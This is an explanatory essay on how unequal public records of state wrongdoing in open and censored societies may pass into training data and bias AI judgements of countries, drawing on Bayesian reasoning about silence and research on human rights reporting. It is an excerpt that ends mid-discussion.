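# How unequal records of wrongdoing in open and censored societies affect AI judgements of countries and institutions

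## How wrongdoing becomes text that a model learns from

Most of what a large language model can tell a user about governments, police forces, armies and companies comes from text that people put on the internet. Much of a state's wrongdoing ends up on record where reporters can publish freely, courts sit in public and archives open their files, but far less does where the government controls the press and the courts. Documentation asymmetry is the difference between two societies in the share of their wrongdoing that ends up on public record. A model that treats the record as complete may judge the better documented society too harshly and the worse documented one too kindly. "Open society" and "censored state" are the two ends of a scale of how freely people can publish evidence against those in power, and real countries lie between them.

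Two shootings show how large the difference can be. On 4 May 1970, soldiers of the Ohio National Guard fired on students at Kent State University during a protest against the Vietnam War, killing four and wounding nine. A student photographer, John Filo, took a picture of a girl kneeling over one of the dead, and newspapers around the world printed it. Later that year, a presidential commission published a report calling the deaths inexcusable. The families sued, and in 1979 they won a settlement and a statement of regret. No guardsman went to prison, but each of these steps left documents.

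Eight years before Kent State, on 2 June 1962, Soviet troops fired on a crowd of strikers and onlookers in Novocherkassk, a city in southern Russia. The workers had walked out because the government announced higher meat and butter prices just as their factory was cutting their pay. The authorities took the bodies out of the city by night, buried them in pairs in unmarked graves in several distant cemeteries, and made nearly 80 people who had helped with the burials sign pledges of silence. A court then sentenced seven of the demonstrators to death. Soviet newspapers printed nothing about the shooting at the time. *Novocherkassk Massacre*, an entry on the university history site Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, dates the first Soviet newspaper article on it to June 1988, 26 years later. Counts of the dead still differ slightly. An official investigation in the early 1990s counted 24,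 while the publisher's summary of Samuel Baron's *Bloody Saturday in the Soviet Union*, a history of the massacre, gives 21.

By any count the Soviet state killed more people at Novocherkassk, and it later executed seven more, yet until the late 1980s the Ohio shooting had a much larger public record. Novocherkassk can be cited only because the cover-up eventually failed, so examples like this leave out any cover-up that worked.

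### From the event to the corpus

A training corpus is the text a language model learns from. An act of wrongdoing reaches the corpus only if several things go right, beginning with a witness who is willing to talk. In Novocherkassk the KGB, the Soviet security police, warned released prisoners to keep quiet, and some residents destroyed their photographs of the dead. Much of the city stayed silent out of fear, so the process failed at this first step without a censor having to delete anything.

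Next, the witness has to reach someone who will write the story down. Soviet troops sealed Novocherkassk with patrols and checkpoints, and its telephone lines to the outside stayed dead. Access also differs between countries. The British journalist Nick Cohen (2011), in the magazine *Standpoint*, argued that Western news organisations put their main Middle Eastern bureaus in Israel because reporters could work from Jerusalem but not from Damascus or Riyadh. On his account, news organisations open bureaus where the press is freer, and more stories come from those places as a result.

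A reporter then needs a publisher. The main Novocherkassk trial was officially open, but the audience came by invitation and the press did not cover it. Governments can also suppress coverage in less crude ways. Reporters Without Borders (RSF, 2026) lists among these the misuse of national security laws and the SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to wear a critic down. Companies and rich individuals can bring such suits even in countries with free elections, which is one reason to think of openness as a scale.

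The reporting rate is the probability that an act of wrongdoing leaves a public record. It can differ greatly between countries because losses multiply across the steps before publication. In an invented example with three steps (witness, reporter, publisher), about 73 acts in 100 reach print if nine in ten survive each step, but only 12 or 13 do if half survive each step. A censor working at all three steps can therefore cut the record to about a sixth without stopping more than half of the stories at any one step. This calculation overstates the loss when a story can get out by several routes, since one leak is enough to create a record.

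After publication, a story still has to get into a corpus. A newspaper article from 1970 has to reach the web, either as a library's scan or in something written about it later. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, then has to visit the page before it disappears, and a government can order the page taken down or close the site. Crawlers usually cannot save pages behind a login. Many developers start from Common Crawl, which Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes as a scrape of as much of the internet as possible. Finally, developers filter the crawl to remove duplicates, spam, garbled text and languages they do not want. Even without censorship at this step, a filter that favours tidy prose may drop an eyewitness's rough post and keep a news agency's clean denial.

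A censored state also produces text of its own, which fills some of the gap left by missing text. Within a day of the shooting, Frol Kozlov, one of the Soviet leaders sent to the city, was on the radio blaming "hooligans" and "provocateurs". The court convicted the seven condemned demonstrators of banditry, a charge that Russia's supreme court threw out in 1991. For decades, what little official record there was described the victims as criminals. Kozlov's broadcast is an early example of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the route from such media to a model "institutional influence". They explain in Good Authority that a government addressing only its own citizens may unintentionally shape the training data in its language.

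Leaked accounts of events that a government has censored can be inaccurate. Radio Liberty, the American-funded station that broadcast into the Soviet Union, carried a fairly detailed account of the Novocherkassk massacre in September 1962, and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn gave a vivid one in *The Gulag Archipelago*, published abroad in 1973. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History describes the information that got out as being of "varying accuracy". Rumours put the dead in the hundreds. Solzhenitsyn repeated stories that the troops had used expanding bullets and that the state had exiled the victims' families, and historians have since rejected both. Secrecy can therefore make a government look worse than it was in a particular case, even if it makes that government look better overall.

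### How a model learns from the corpus

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. At each position it assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this sum as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

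Here wₜ is the word at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it after seeing the words before it. The sum covers only the text in the corpus. A shooting with ten thousand pages about it therefore adds ten thousand pages' worth of terms, while one with no pages adds none, even if the pages are missing because a censor kept them from being written.

The model does not necessarily treat a lack of recorded wrongdoing as evidence of innocence, because the same corpus contains histories of Soviet censorship, reports on jailed journalists and many arguments about how far to trust official statistics. A model that predicts those texts well has learned something about why some records are thin. The formula does not determine whether the model uses that knowledge when a user asks it to compare two governments.

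Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions in the same style. In post-training, developers then shape how the model answers. They show it examples of good replies, rate its attempts so that the better-rated kind becomes more common, and write rules for it to follow. A developer can teach a model to hedge about every government, or to be blunt about one and tactful about another.

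A slanted answer can thus come from the training text or from the developer, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer alone. Waight and colleagues point out that most public worry is about direct control, meaning who builds the models, who regulates them, and how developers adjust them after training. Documentation asymmetry would work through the text, so it could affect a model whose developers had no political aim, and changing the model's owner would not fix it.

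### Moynihan's Law

People suspected that complaints were a poor guide to abuse long before language models existed. This idea is often called Moynihan's Law, after Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the American ambassador to the United Nations in the mid-1970s and later a senator. In its usual wording, the amount of human rights violations in a country is "always an inverse function of the amount of complaints" heard from there, meaning that more complaints come from countries with fewer violations.

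The attribution to Moynihan is uncertain. *The Wit and Wisdom of Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, a page of quotations from Tufts University, his old university, prints the sentence without a source or date. Cohen quoted it in 2011, eight years after Moynihan's death, and said Moynihan composed it while watching dictatorships heap abuse on democracies, but named no speech or article. A different saying, which mentions no inverse function, is better attested. Joshua Muravchik's *The Uncertain Crusade* (1986), a study of President Carter's human rights policy that the Reagan Library (2024) has put online, credits Moynihan with the remark that if a country's newspapers are full of good news, its jails are full of good people. The book's acknowledgements thank a member of Moynihan's staff for source materials, so Muravchik was at least in a position to know.

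The inverse-function version is too strong if taken as a law. It implies that a free country becomes safer when its police become more violent and its citizens complain more as a result. Cohen admired the saying but doubted that it held everywhere. In the version that The Jerusalem Post carried, he noted that America was responsible for many great crimes while Moynihan was serving it. His explanation of the law also combines two effects. Free reporters expose a larger share of abuses, and this exposure keeps abuses down. The second effect is a political claim that could be false in a given country even if the first is true. Only the first, a difference in reporting rates, matters for what a model learns.

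### Placing countries on the scale

To test any of this, researchers need a measure of how open a country is, and they usually choose the World Press Freedom Index. Reporters Without Borders gives each country a yearly score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a freer press. The score is based on five indicators, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN, 2026) lists as political context, economic context, socio-cultural framework, legal framework and safety. The edition of 30 April 2026 covers 180 countries and territories, and Euronews (2026) reported a decline in 100 of them. For the first time, more than half of all countries fell into the two worst categories, "difficult" and "very serious". Norway came first for the tenth year running and Eritrea last for the third, according to *Press Freedom Index* (2026), a summary from UNRIC, a United Nations information office.

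The index measures the conditions under which journalists work, not the reporting rate. GIJN noted that the United States ranked 64th in 2026, between Botswana and Panama. Their similar ranks are weak evidence that official misconduct is recorded about as fully in Botswana as in the United States. Wealth, population, language and foreign interest also add to the record, and the index is not designed to capture them. It is a reasonable proxy for the reporting rate at the extremes but a rough one in the middle.

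### The argument in numbered form

The case that models inherit the problem has three premises:

1. Open societies record a larger share of their wrongdoing than censored states do.
2. The difference survives into training corpora.
3. Models follow the volume and tone of records without allowing for how the records arose.

Conclusion: models judge open societies too harshly relative to censored ones.

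The conclusion is about how a model judges open societies relative to censored states. A model could rank every open society above every censored state and still support the conclusion, if the gap between them were smaller than their conduct warrants. The conclusion does not imply that open societies deserve better scores across the board, because their well-documented abuses are still abuses.

The most plausible claim is that censored societies record less of their wrongdoing, and the Soviet cover-up of the 1962 Novocherkassk massacre supports it. But exiles, defectors and foreign broadcasters report some of what censors suppress, and open societies also classify files. It is less clear that the gap in records carries over into training data. A model trained today can learn about Novocherkassk from plenty of material, including memoirs, a scholarly history and KGB papers that a Russian journal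 published in 1993. The gap is probably widest for recent events under governments still in power, and probably narrows once a regime falls and its archives open.

Most of the dispute is over how models treat the records they have. Human judges have made the mistake that the third premise describes. Muravchik quotes a United Nations official who said that the committees receiving governments' reports on their own human rights records tended to take the glowing reports of notorious abusers at face value and to pick over the self-critical reports of democracies, sometimes with hostility. This is one official's impression, quoted in a book that argues a case, but it is telling because the committee members almost certainly knew those governments' reputations. They also knew how the reports were produced and, by this account, still relied on them.

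The argument also requires the society with more recorded accusations to have the more negative coverage overall, but it can have the less negative coverage. An open society produces a great many accusations, but also a great deal of text about football, schools and holidays. A censored state that foreigners write little about may appear in English mainly in reports on its prisons. A model that responds to the number of accusations will then judge the open society harshly, but if it responds to their share of everything written about a country, it may judge the censored state more harshly. In that case the argument's conclusion would fail, even if the two societies' records were as unequal as its first premise supposes.

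## What a report, or the absence of one, shows

The size of a country's public record of wrongdoing depends on two quantities:

recorded wrongdoing = actual wrongdoing × reporting rate

Suppose police in country A torture 100 people in a year, and 60% of the cases are recorded, which gives 60 reports. Police in country B torture 1,000 people in the same year, and 3% of the cases are recorded, which gives 30. Judging by the number of reports, A looks twice as bad as B, although police in B tortured ten times as many people.

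The order flips because the reporting rates differ by a factor of 20 and the conduct by only a factor of 10. If the reporting rates differed by less than a factor of 10, the counts would put the countries in the right order but understate the difference between them. For example, if 12% of B's cases reached the record, B would have 120 reports and would look twice as bad as A when it is ten times as bad.

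### Why counts alone are not enough

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard statistical version of this formula. Events happen at an average rate λ and each has a probability p of being recorded, so the expected number of reports is λp. A low count can mean few events, or many events with poor reporting. B's 30 reports fit 1,000 cases at a reporting rate of 3%, 300 cases at 10%, or 30 cases at 100%. As Brennan and colleagues point out, perfect reporting always fits the data. Anyone who compares raw counts assumes that reporting is perfect, or at least that the two reporting rates are equal.

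More years of reports from the same source only give a more precise measure of the rate of wrongdoing multiplied by the rate of reporting. To separate the two, researchers add other variables. Some, such as civil war, should predict wrongdoing, and others, such as press freedom, should predict reporting. This can still fail. Brennan and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations with 50 data points each, in which one variable drove the events and another drove the reporting. The estimates varied so widely that an analyst could not have told whether the reporting variable raised or lowered the reporting rate, however strong its real effect. The problem gets worse when the same variable affects both wrongdoing and reporting, as repression plausibly does, because a government that tortures more people has more to hide.

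Reporting can be unequal even without censorship. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied the reports that residents of New York and Chicago send to their city governments about problems such as fallen trees. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, the faster neighbourhoods tended to be richer, whiter, more crowded and better educated. Liu and colleagues also proved that separating the incident rate from the reporting rate in such data requires duplicate reports of the same incident.

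Counts also need a common definition of an incident. In *Violations of Human Rights*, the statistician Herbert Spirer (1990) compared 1987 estimates of the number of political prisoners in Cuba. The Cuban foreign ministry gave fewer than 800, Amnesty International as many as several thousand, and the United States government more than 15,000. The ministry left out people jailed for trying to leave the country or for refusing military service, so at least part of the gap came from the definition.

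Trends within one country are safer to rely on if the reporting rate holds steady. Spirer noted that four counts of political killings in El Salvador differed by up to a factor of three but tended to rise and fall together, so they could at least show whether killings were increasing. But according to HuffPost's *In Syria, Uncovering the Truth Behind a Number*, recorded killings often drop when violence surges, because counting becomes too dangerous.

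### Missing not at random

Gaps in a record do less harm if they arise by chance. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three ways data can be missing, which *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) restates. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data, as when a flood destroys one shelf of an archive. They are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on things the researcher can see. For example, reports may be scarcer from villages than from cities, but a researcher who knows which places are villages can compare them with each other. Data are missing not at random if the chance that a fact reaches the record depends on the fact itself, or on something else that nobody observed. This happens when a government hides killings because its own soldiers carried them out.

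*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) explains that "missing at random" is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the reasons for gaps in the data and still draw correct conclusions. Censorship breaks that condition, so an analyst who treats the surviving records as a fair sample can go badly wrong, and collecting more records of the same kind will not fix the error.

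The available records alone cannot show that others are missing not at random. *When Missing Data Speak*, a paper on health readings that patients submit themselves, recommends looking for indirect signs, such as gaps that cluster just before a medical emergency. A local newspaper that stops appearing in the week of a protest would be a comparable sign.

Sometimes a value affects its own chance of being recorded, which statisticians call "self-censoring". The data then do not determine the true average, and *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* suggests trying a range of assumptions about the missing part. For the two invented countries, with 60 reports from A and 30 from B, B has more wrongdoing whenever A's reporting rate is more than twice B's. An observer who knows neither rate may still be confident that A's is more than twice B's.

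Even an observer who knew B's exact reporting rate could not assume that its 30 known cases resemble the 970 unknown ones. HuffPost points out that many people remember a large killing, whereas a man taken from his house at night leaves few witnesses, who may be afraid to talk. This makes large events more likely to be reported, but a censor may also work hardest to hide them.

### What silence is worth

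Often the question is about one event and not a total. Did the army commit a massacre in this province, given that no source mentions one? Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer. Suppose the probability of a massacre was 10% before anyone checked the record, and that nobody ever reports a massacre that did not happen. Let u be the share of massacres that go unreported. Then:

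P(massacre | silence) = 0.1u / (0.1u + 0.9)

If the probability that a massacre took place is initially 10%, finding no reports of one lowers it to about 0.6% in an open society where 5% of massacres go unreported, but only to about 7.2% in a censored state where 70% do. When neither place has any reports, a massacre is therefore about 13 times as likely to have happened in the censored state.

Silence was still weak evidence in the censored state, contrary to the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that failing to find evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis whenever that evidence was more likely to exist if the hypothesis were true. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, a bear probably has not visited. But if a friend in the cabin covers up any bear tracks,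 there will be none either way, and their absence is not evidence. If a censor is perfectly efficient, u equals 1 and silence likewise leaves the probability at 10%.

Stephens adds that someone must have looked. Training a language model on hardly any text in a country's main language does not count, in any useful sense, as looking at that country's local news.

The more likely an event would have been to leave a trace, the more strongly silence suggests that it did not happen. The philosopher Timothy McGrew breaks this likelihood into three steps. A writer has to notice the event, then record it, and the record has to survive and reach modern readers. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) applies these steps to a dispute over the Gospels. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of a trace. For an event that is as likely as not to have happened, silence raises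 the probability that it did not happen from 50% to 79% if each step has a 90% chance, but to less than 60% if each has a 67% chance.

Milstead then applies the method to second-hand silence. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, an early bishop, did not know the Gospel of John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions that he did. For Eusebius to provide that evidence, both he and Papias had to notice the relevant fact, write it down and have their texts survive, which makes six steps. If each step had a 60% chance, the chance of all six is about 5%, so the silence is very weak evidence. A language model's silence about an event is also second-hand, because news of the event has to get from a witness to the training corpus, and the model then has to retain it.

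Historians have also used a stricter test. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, reports the conditions that John Lange set out in 1966: a surviving document does not mention the event, its author meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. A complete register of deaths in custody might meet these conditions, but an ordinary newspaper would not, because its editors never meant to list everything.

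If two societies start with the same probability of a massacre, silence is weaker evidence of innocence in the one where more massacres go unreported. This comparison does not depend on exact figures, so the invented 5% and 70% above do not affect it. Duncan fairly objects that nobody can supply the numbers Bayes' rule needs, and doubts that the rule helps much. Duncan thinks people accept an argument from silence largely because they trust the expert who makes it. For example, when Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog that did not bark that the thief was someone the dog knew, nobody in the story asks whether the dog was asleep or drugged.

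### "If that were true I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has analysed the everyday version of this reasoning, including in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, illustrates it with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because the newspapers would have reported it. Leaving aside a clause about lucky accidents, Goldberg's conditions for such a belief to count as knowledge are:

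1. There is a source that tends to report such things.
2. The source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. The person has come across no such report.
5. The person would have come across a report if the source had published one.

Victoria meets all five conditions. A Soviet newspaper reader who concluded in 1970 that no troops had fired on strikers in Novocherkassk would have failed the reliability condition. Waiting a little longer would not have helped, because the first Soviet article about the shooting appeared 18 years later. A language model can fail the time condition, because its training data stop at some date, and the last condition, because a report may sit in an archive that no crawler reached.

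Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on Goldberg and accept a related requirement from the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence must spread beyond the source that first found it, as when a news agency passes on what its local reporter saw. An account in one small exile newsletter may not meet this requirement.

Goldberg separates knowledge from justification. To be justified, Victoria has to be sensitive to the conditions that make her sources reliable, such as how her community gathers and distributes news. She could be justified and still be wrong if her usual newspapers were unable to report a real declaration of war for one hour. She could also be right without justification. Similarly, a language model that treats every silence alike could happen to be right about a country, and it would pass a test that only checks whether its verdict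 is correct.

### Hard cases

A censored state may have little to hide, so someone who infers from a lack of reports that it has committed no massacre may be right, but only by accident. Bayruns García describes Thomas, an 18th-century Philadelphian who hears that settlers attacked a Native American village and doesn't believe it because the *Pennsylvania Gazette* has not reported it. In the story the attack did not happen, so Thomas is right. But newspapers of the time rarely reported such attacks, and he would have reached the same conclusion if it had happened.

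That silence is not evidence of guilt either. In the calculation above, silence never raises the probability of a massacre above its starting point. If the probability in the censored state starts at 1%, silence lowers it to about 0.7%. Censorship may justify a higher starting probability if governments that censor also tend to kill more people, but that requires separate evidence.

A refusal to answer a direct question can be more informative. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) argue in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that silence is incriminating when someone would like to deny a charge but has reason not to lie. They gave 325 British participants short dialogues in which a politician ignores a question about whether a tax reform has worked. Participants took the silence as evidence that it had not. The effect was stronger when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, and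 when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal. On this account, a government that faces no penalty for lying would deny the charge whether or not it was true, so its denial is weak evidence of innocence and its silence probably has some other cause.

A free press sometimes publishes false reports. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, when he was still alive. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a massacre is reported when none took place. In the open society, this hardly changes how much the absence of a report lowers the probability of a massacre, but a report now raises that probability from 10% to about 84% instead of to 100%. In the censored state, where only 30% of real massacres get reported, a report raises it to about 63% with the same 2% chance of a false report. A single unconfirmed report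 from a censored state therefore deserves more caution, unless false reports are rarer there.

False reports also inflate the count. Ten false reports would raise country A's count from 60 to 70 and make A look even worse compared with B. A free press can print corrections, but they help only if the corpus includes them along with the errors.

A free press can also miss real abuses at home. Bayruns García imagines Jim, a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s, who hears that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. Jim wrongly dismisses this because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have covered it. Bayruns García suggests that the press misses such abuses because prejudiced reporters may disbelieve the witnesses who know most, and because the newspapers that do carry such stories tend to have less money and fewer readers. *Freedom's Journal*, a black-owned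 New York paper of the 1820s, rebutted a rival's claim that enslaved people on Southern plantations were mostly content, but it lasted only two years. An open society's average reporting rate of 60% could hide a much lower rate for abuses against some groups. A model that always treated a lack of reports from that country as reliable evidence that no abuse had occurred would judge the country too favourably on those abuses.

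Some events became famous although a government tried to suppress them. The war in Syria has left an enormous record. ACLED (2018), an organisation that collects data on armed conflict, cites a survey that found more than 30 initiatives gathering information on the violence. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) identified 191,369 deaths between March 2011 and April 2014. It also found 12,270 identifiable people killed in detention, where a state has the most control over who can see what happens. Price, Gohdes and Ball (2014) report that the UN's human rights office asked the Syrian government for information in September 2013 and April 2014 and had received no response when their report came out.

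A low reporting rate is no reason to doubt deaths that several independent groups have documented, but even a well-known case can have an incomplete record. HRDAG's *14 Questions about Counting Casualties in Syria* describes using statistical methods to estimate how many people are missing from the counts. A model trained on many reports about Syria's prisons might underestimate the abuse in equally bad prisons in a state with fewer reports. Unequal records can distort comparisons between two censored states as well as between an open society and a censored one.

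### Propaganda, bad news and thin data

Propaganda adds slanted or false text to the record, whereas documentation asymmetry could exist even if every sentence in the corpus were true. The two usually occur together, as they did at Novocherkassk, but Brooks treats them separately in writing about how to read historical documents. He warns that the more official a text is, the less reliable it may be, and he calls gaps made by suppression "artificial silence". A historian can sometimes detect such a gap by comparing early and late documents in the same series. The distinction matters in practice for a training corpus because a developer could delete every piece of propaganda and the gaps would remain.

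Negativity in news is the preference of editors and readers for bad news over good. If it were equally strong in two countries with equally free newspapers, it would make both look worse and leave the comparison between them roughly intact. Censorship distorts the comparison, because editors in a censored country are not free to print bad news about their government. Comparing coverage of foreign scandals can separate the two effects, since a censor usually has little reason to hide them. A general preference for bad news should appear in both countries' foreign coverage, while documentation asymmetry should appear mainly in their coverage of their own rulers.

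Plain lack of data is hardest to separate from censorship, because many poor countries have both. ACLED notes that rural areas get less coverage because they are harder to reach, and that mobile phones improve reporting but are not available everywhere. It also lists bias from the allegiance of media and local organisations to parties in a conflict, which is closer to documentation asymmetry. Poor phone coverage reduces the number of reports about weddings and football as well as killings, so a poor country with a free press may have a thin record on every subject. A rich censored state has plenty of text about itself but little about its government's crimes. Better phone networks would greatly improve the poor country's record, but they would help in the censored state only if people could use them to report abuses without being caught.

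## What human rights researchers found about unequal reporting

Political scientists faced the problem of unequal records long before language models existed, because they also had to judge governments from text. Most relied on two yearly publications, Amnesty International's annual report and the US State Department's *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, which Congress has required since the 1970s. To compare countries statistically, they had readers called coders give each country's entry a numerical score.

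Two sets of scores became standard. The Political Terror Scale runs from 1, for a country under the rule of law where political violence is rare or absent, to 5, for one where terror has spread to the whole population. It scores the Amnesty and State Department entries separately. The CIRI dataset, named after David Cingranelli and David Richards, gives each country 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four abuses (political imprisonment, torture, political killing and disappearance), so the best total is 8. Under its early guide, a country got 2 points if an abuse had not occurred, 1 for up to 49 cases and 0 for 50 or more. The reports rarely give exact figures, so coders mostly go by the wording. In both projects, coders are meant to score what the text says, even where it may be slanted. They are therefore close to the kind of reader described in the argument's third premise, and any unevenness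 in the reports passes into the scores.

### The information paradox

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink briefly describe what they call the information paradox. As activists document more abuses, and more kinds of abuse, a country's conduct can appear to be getting worse when only the information about it has improved.

The idea became more important when some statistical studies found that countries' scores did not improve after they ratified human rights treaties. Critics replied that ratification might bring closer scrutiny, which would uncover more abuse. *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, a 2010 draft paper by Clark and Sikkink, tests the scores for this effect, mainly in Latin America.

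The researchers first counted the words in each country's entry. A longer entry may simply mean that the government did more harm, so to hold actual abuse constant, they used the score from the other organisation's report and the country's score from the year before. With both held fixed, a longer Amnesty entry still went with a worse score. Each extra 100 words moved the score by slightly less than a hundredth of the distance between best and worst. The standard deviation of Amnesty entry length was about 700 words, which corresponds to roughly a fifth of a point on the five-point scale.

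For State Department entries the effect was much smaller. They grew by an average of 344 words a year between 1981 and 2006, but 25 years of growth at that rate would worsen a score by only about a tenth of a point. CIRI scores did not respond to the length of State Department entries at all, though they did respond to Amnesty's. (The draft contradicts itself about which end of its rescaled scores is the bad one. These figures follow its discussion of the results, where higher means worse.)

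Clark and Sikkink admit that their control for actual abuse is rough. If the other organisation's score misses some of the abuse, longer entries may still reflect worse conduct, so the small effect could be even smaller.

In Brazil, a more striking case, a military government ruled from 1964 to 1985 and killed most of its political victims between 1971 and 1974. A later official commission found no killings or disappearances of political opponents after the return to civilian rule. Yet Brazil's average on the Political Terror Scale, where higher scores are worse, rose from 3 in the 1970s and 1980s to about 4 in the two democratic decades that followed. Its CIRI total, where lower scores are worse, fell from 4.4 to 3.3. In 1976 Amnesty described 800 political prisoners, 23 disappeared people and systematic torture, and coders gave that report a 3. They gave a 4 to the State Department's report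 for 1987, which covered beatings in police custody and violence against peasants in land disputes.

Part of the change came from a broader definition of abuse, as Amnesty had moved from political prisoners towards police brutality and the state's failure to prosecute hired gunmen. Part of it probably came from a higher reporting rate, since Brazil's generals had refused Amnesty's requests to visit, and local groups later began to track police killings. Clark and Sikkink think it "quite possible" that the police were just as violent towards criminal suspects under the generals, when nobody recorded it. But they have no count from those years, and some of the worsening may have been real, since the State Department wrote in 1987 that such incidents were apparently becoming more frequent.

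Truth commissions, inquiries that collect victims' names after a dictatorship or war, provide better evidence to compare with the scores. Clark and Sikkink plotted yearly deaths and disappearances in Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Guatemala and Peru against the scores. Killings rose and fell sharply, but the scores stayed bad for years after the killings had subsided. Under CIRI's thresholds, a fall from 5,000 killings to 50 does not improve a government's score. Clark and Sikkink also suspect that a country's bad reputation keeps researchers looking for abuses there. However, they compared the plotted lines by eye, and the commissions counted only deaths and disappearances. Torture and imprisonment may have continued after the killings fell, in which case the bad scores were accurate.

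The Guatemalan army's killings peaked between 1980 and 1983, in what a UN-sponsored commission later found to be a genocide of the Maya. State Department entries scored 4 throughout those years and continued to score 4, with an occasional 5, until 1997. CIRI's scores even improved slightly during the genocide. Clark and Sikkink suggest that a government that kills all its presumed opponents has few political prisoners left to count. Repression had also forced two of the most prominent local human rights groups to close, and effective groups did not operate again until the mid-1980s. The later years were far less deadly, but many more people were recording abuses.

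Amnesty still understood at the time how serious the situation was, and its entries scored 5 from 1977 to 1985. Destroying local records does not always allow a government to hide a massacre from a determined organisation abroad.

### Torture in Sweden

Brazil and Guatemala show how a country's record changes as the country opens up, but the argument about language models needs a comparison between countries. The closest case study is about Sweden. Amnesty and the State Department have repeatedly described allegations of ill treatment and torture by Swedish security forces, though few people associate Sweden with torture. In *Ill Treatment and Torture in Sweden*, Eck and Fariss (2018) try to explain why.

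They trace these reports to the openness of the Swedish bureaucracy, which lets outsiders learn about allegations of abuse by government agents. Coders who follow the wording of a report may give a worse score to a country whose entry contains many allegations, even though an allegation does not establish guilt.

A scale with a category for "no violations" especially disadvantages transparent countries. Suppose, hypothetically, that police in two countries each torture 20 people a year, and that cases are recorded independently of one another. If 60% of cases are recorded in the first country, the chance that a year passes with no recorded case is about one in 90 million. If 3% are recorded in the second, the chance is 54%, so that country would earn a clean score in more than half of all years for the same conduct. A fairly large transparent country can hardly ever earn a clean score, because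 somebody will have made a credible complaint.

Eck and Fariss conclude that comparisons between countries may be biased if they ignore how transparent each country's institutions are. Fariss has also built a statistical model to correct for changes in reporting standards over time.

The Swedish case explains the mechanism better than any other, but it cannot show how large the effect is, because a surprising case is a poor guide to the average one. It also does not show how many people the police mistreat in less transparent states. Most readers will assume that the number is higher in many of them, and they are probably right, but they are relying on what they already know about those states rather than on a count of allegations.

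### Which countries get the attention

If openness produces more documents, open countries should attract more reports than closed ones with similar conduct. *Transnational Information Politics* (Ron, Ramos and Rodgers, 2005) tested this on 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty International published about 148 countries between 1986 and 2000.

They estimated that each step up the five-point scale of abuse went with about 25% more background reports and about 80% more press releases. Wealth, American military aid and earlier attention from Amnesty also affected the amount of reporting. Other things being equal, an economy a thousand times as large as another would attract about 2.4 times as many press releases. Coverage of a country's abuses in *The Economist* and *Newsweek* also went with more press releases, and a separate month-by-month analysis suggested that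 Amnesty and the magazines influenced each other.

Neither political openness nor the number of non-governmental organisations in a country had a statistically significant effect on either kind of publication, though Ron and colleagues had expected both to matter. They suggest that openness may have opposing effects, since freer countries tend to be less repressive but have more journalists and campaigners.

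This result is weaker evidence against the first premise than it seems, because the test's measure of abuse can miss what states hide. To compare countries with similar conduct, Ron and colleagues had to use the Political Terror Scale, which coders derive from the Amnesty and State Department reports. If a censored state hides half of its torture from both organisations, its score will be too good, and the small amount Amnesty publishes about it will seem to match its conduct. The regression can therefore show that Amnesty did not write more about open countries given the abuse that had come to light, but not how much abuse stayed hidden.

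Amnesty issued more press releases about the United States (136) than about any other country. It issued 103 about Britain and 64 about Rwanda, where war and genocide killed about a million people in the same period. The United States also topped Human Rights Watch's list for 1991 to 2000. Staff at both organisations told Ron and colleagues that this focus was partly deliberate. They said that powerful countries set an example for others, and that criticising Western governments helped to answer the charge that human rights groups only criticised poor countries. So the United States has an unusually large record partly because campaigners chose to write about it, and a country as free but less important would not get the same attention.

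The two Koreas show how poorly the number of reports on a country can match coders' judgement of it. South Korea was the subject of 305 background reports, the sixth highest total. North Korea was outside the top ten, so it had no more than the 178 reports on tenth-placed India. Ranking the two by number of reports would have made South Korea look much worse. But coders gave North Korea the worst possible score in every year, because a few pages describing a whole system of repression can be more damning than hundreds of pages about particular cases.

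The American press provides another test. Wade Cole (2010) searched *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1980 to 2000 for country names within ten words of a phrase about human rights, then used regressions to find out what kinds of country the papers mentioned in this way. If the information paradox affected coverage, countries with a free press, good communications and many links to international organisations should have appeared more often than their conduct warranted.

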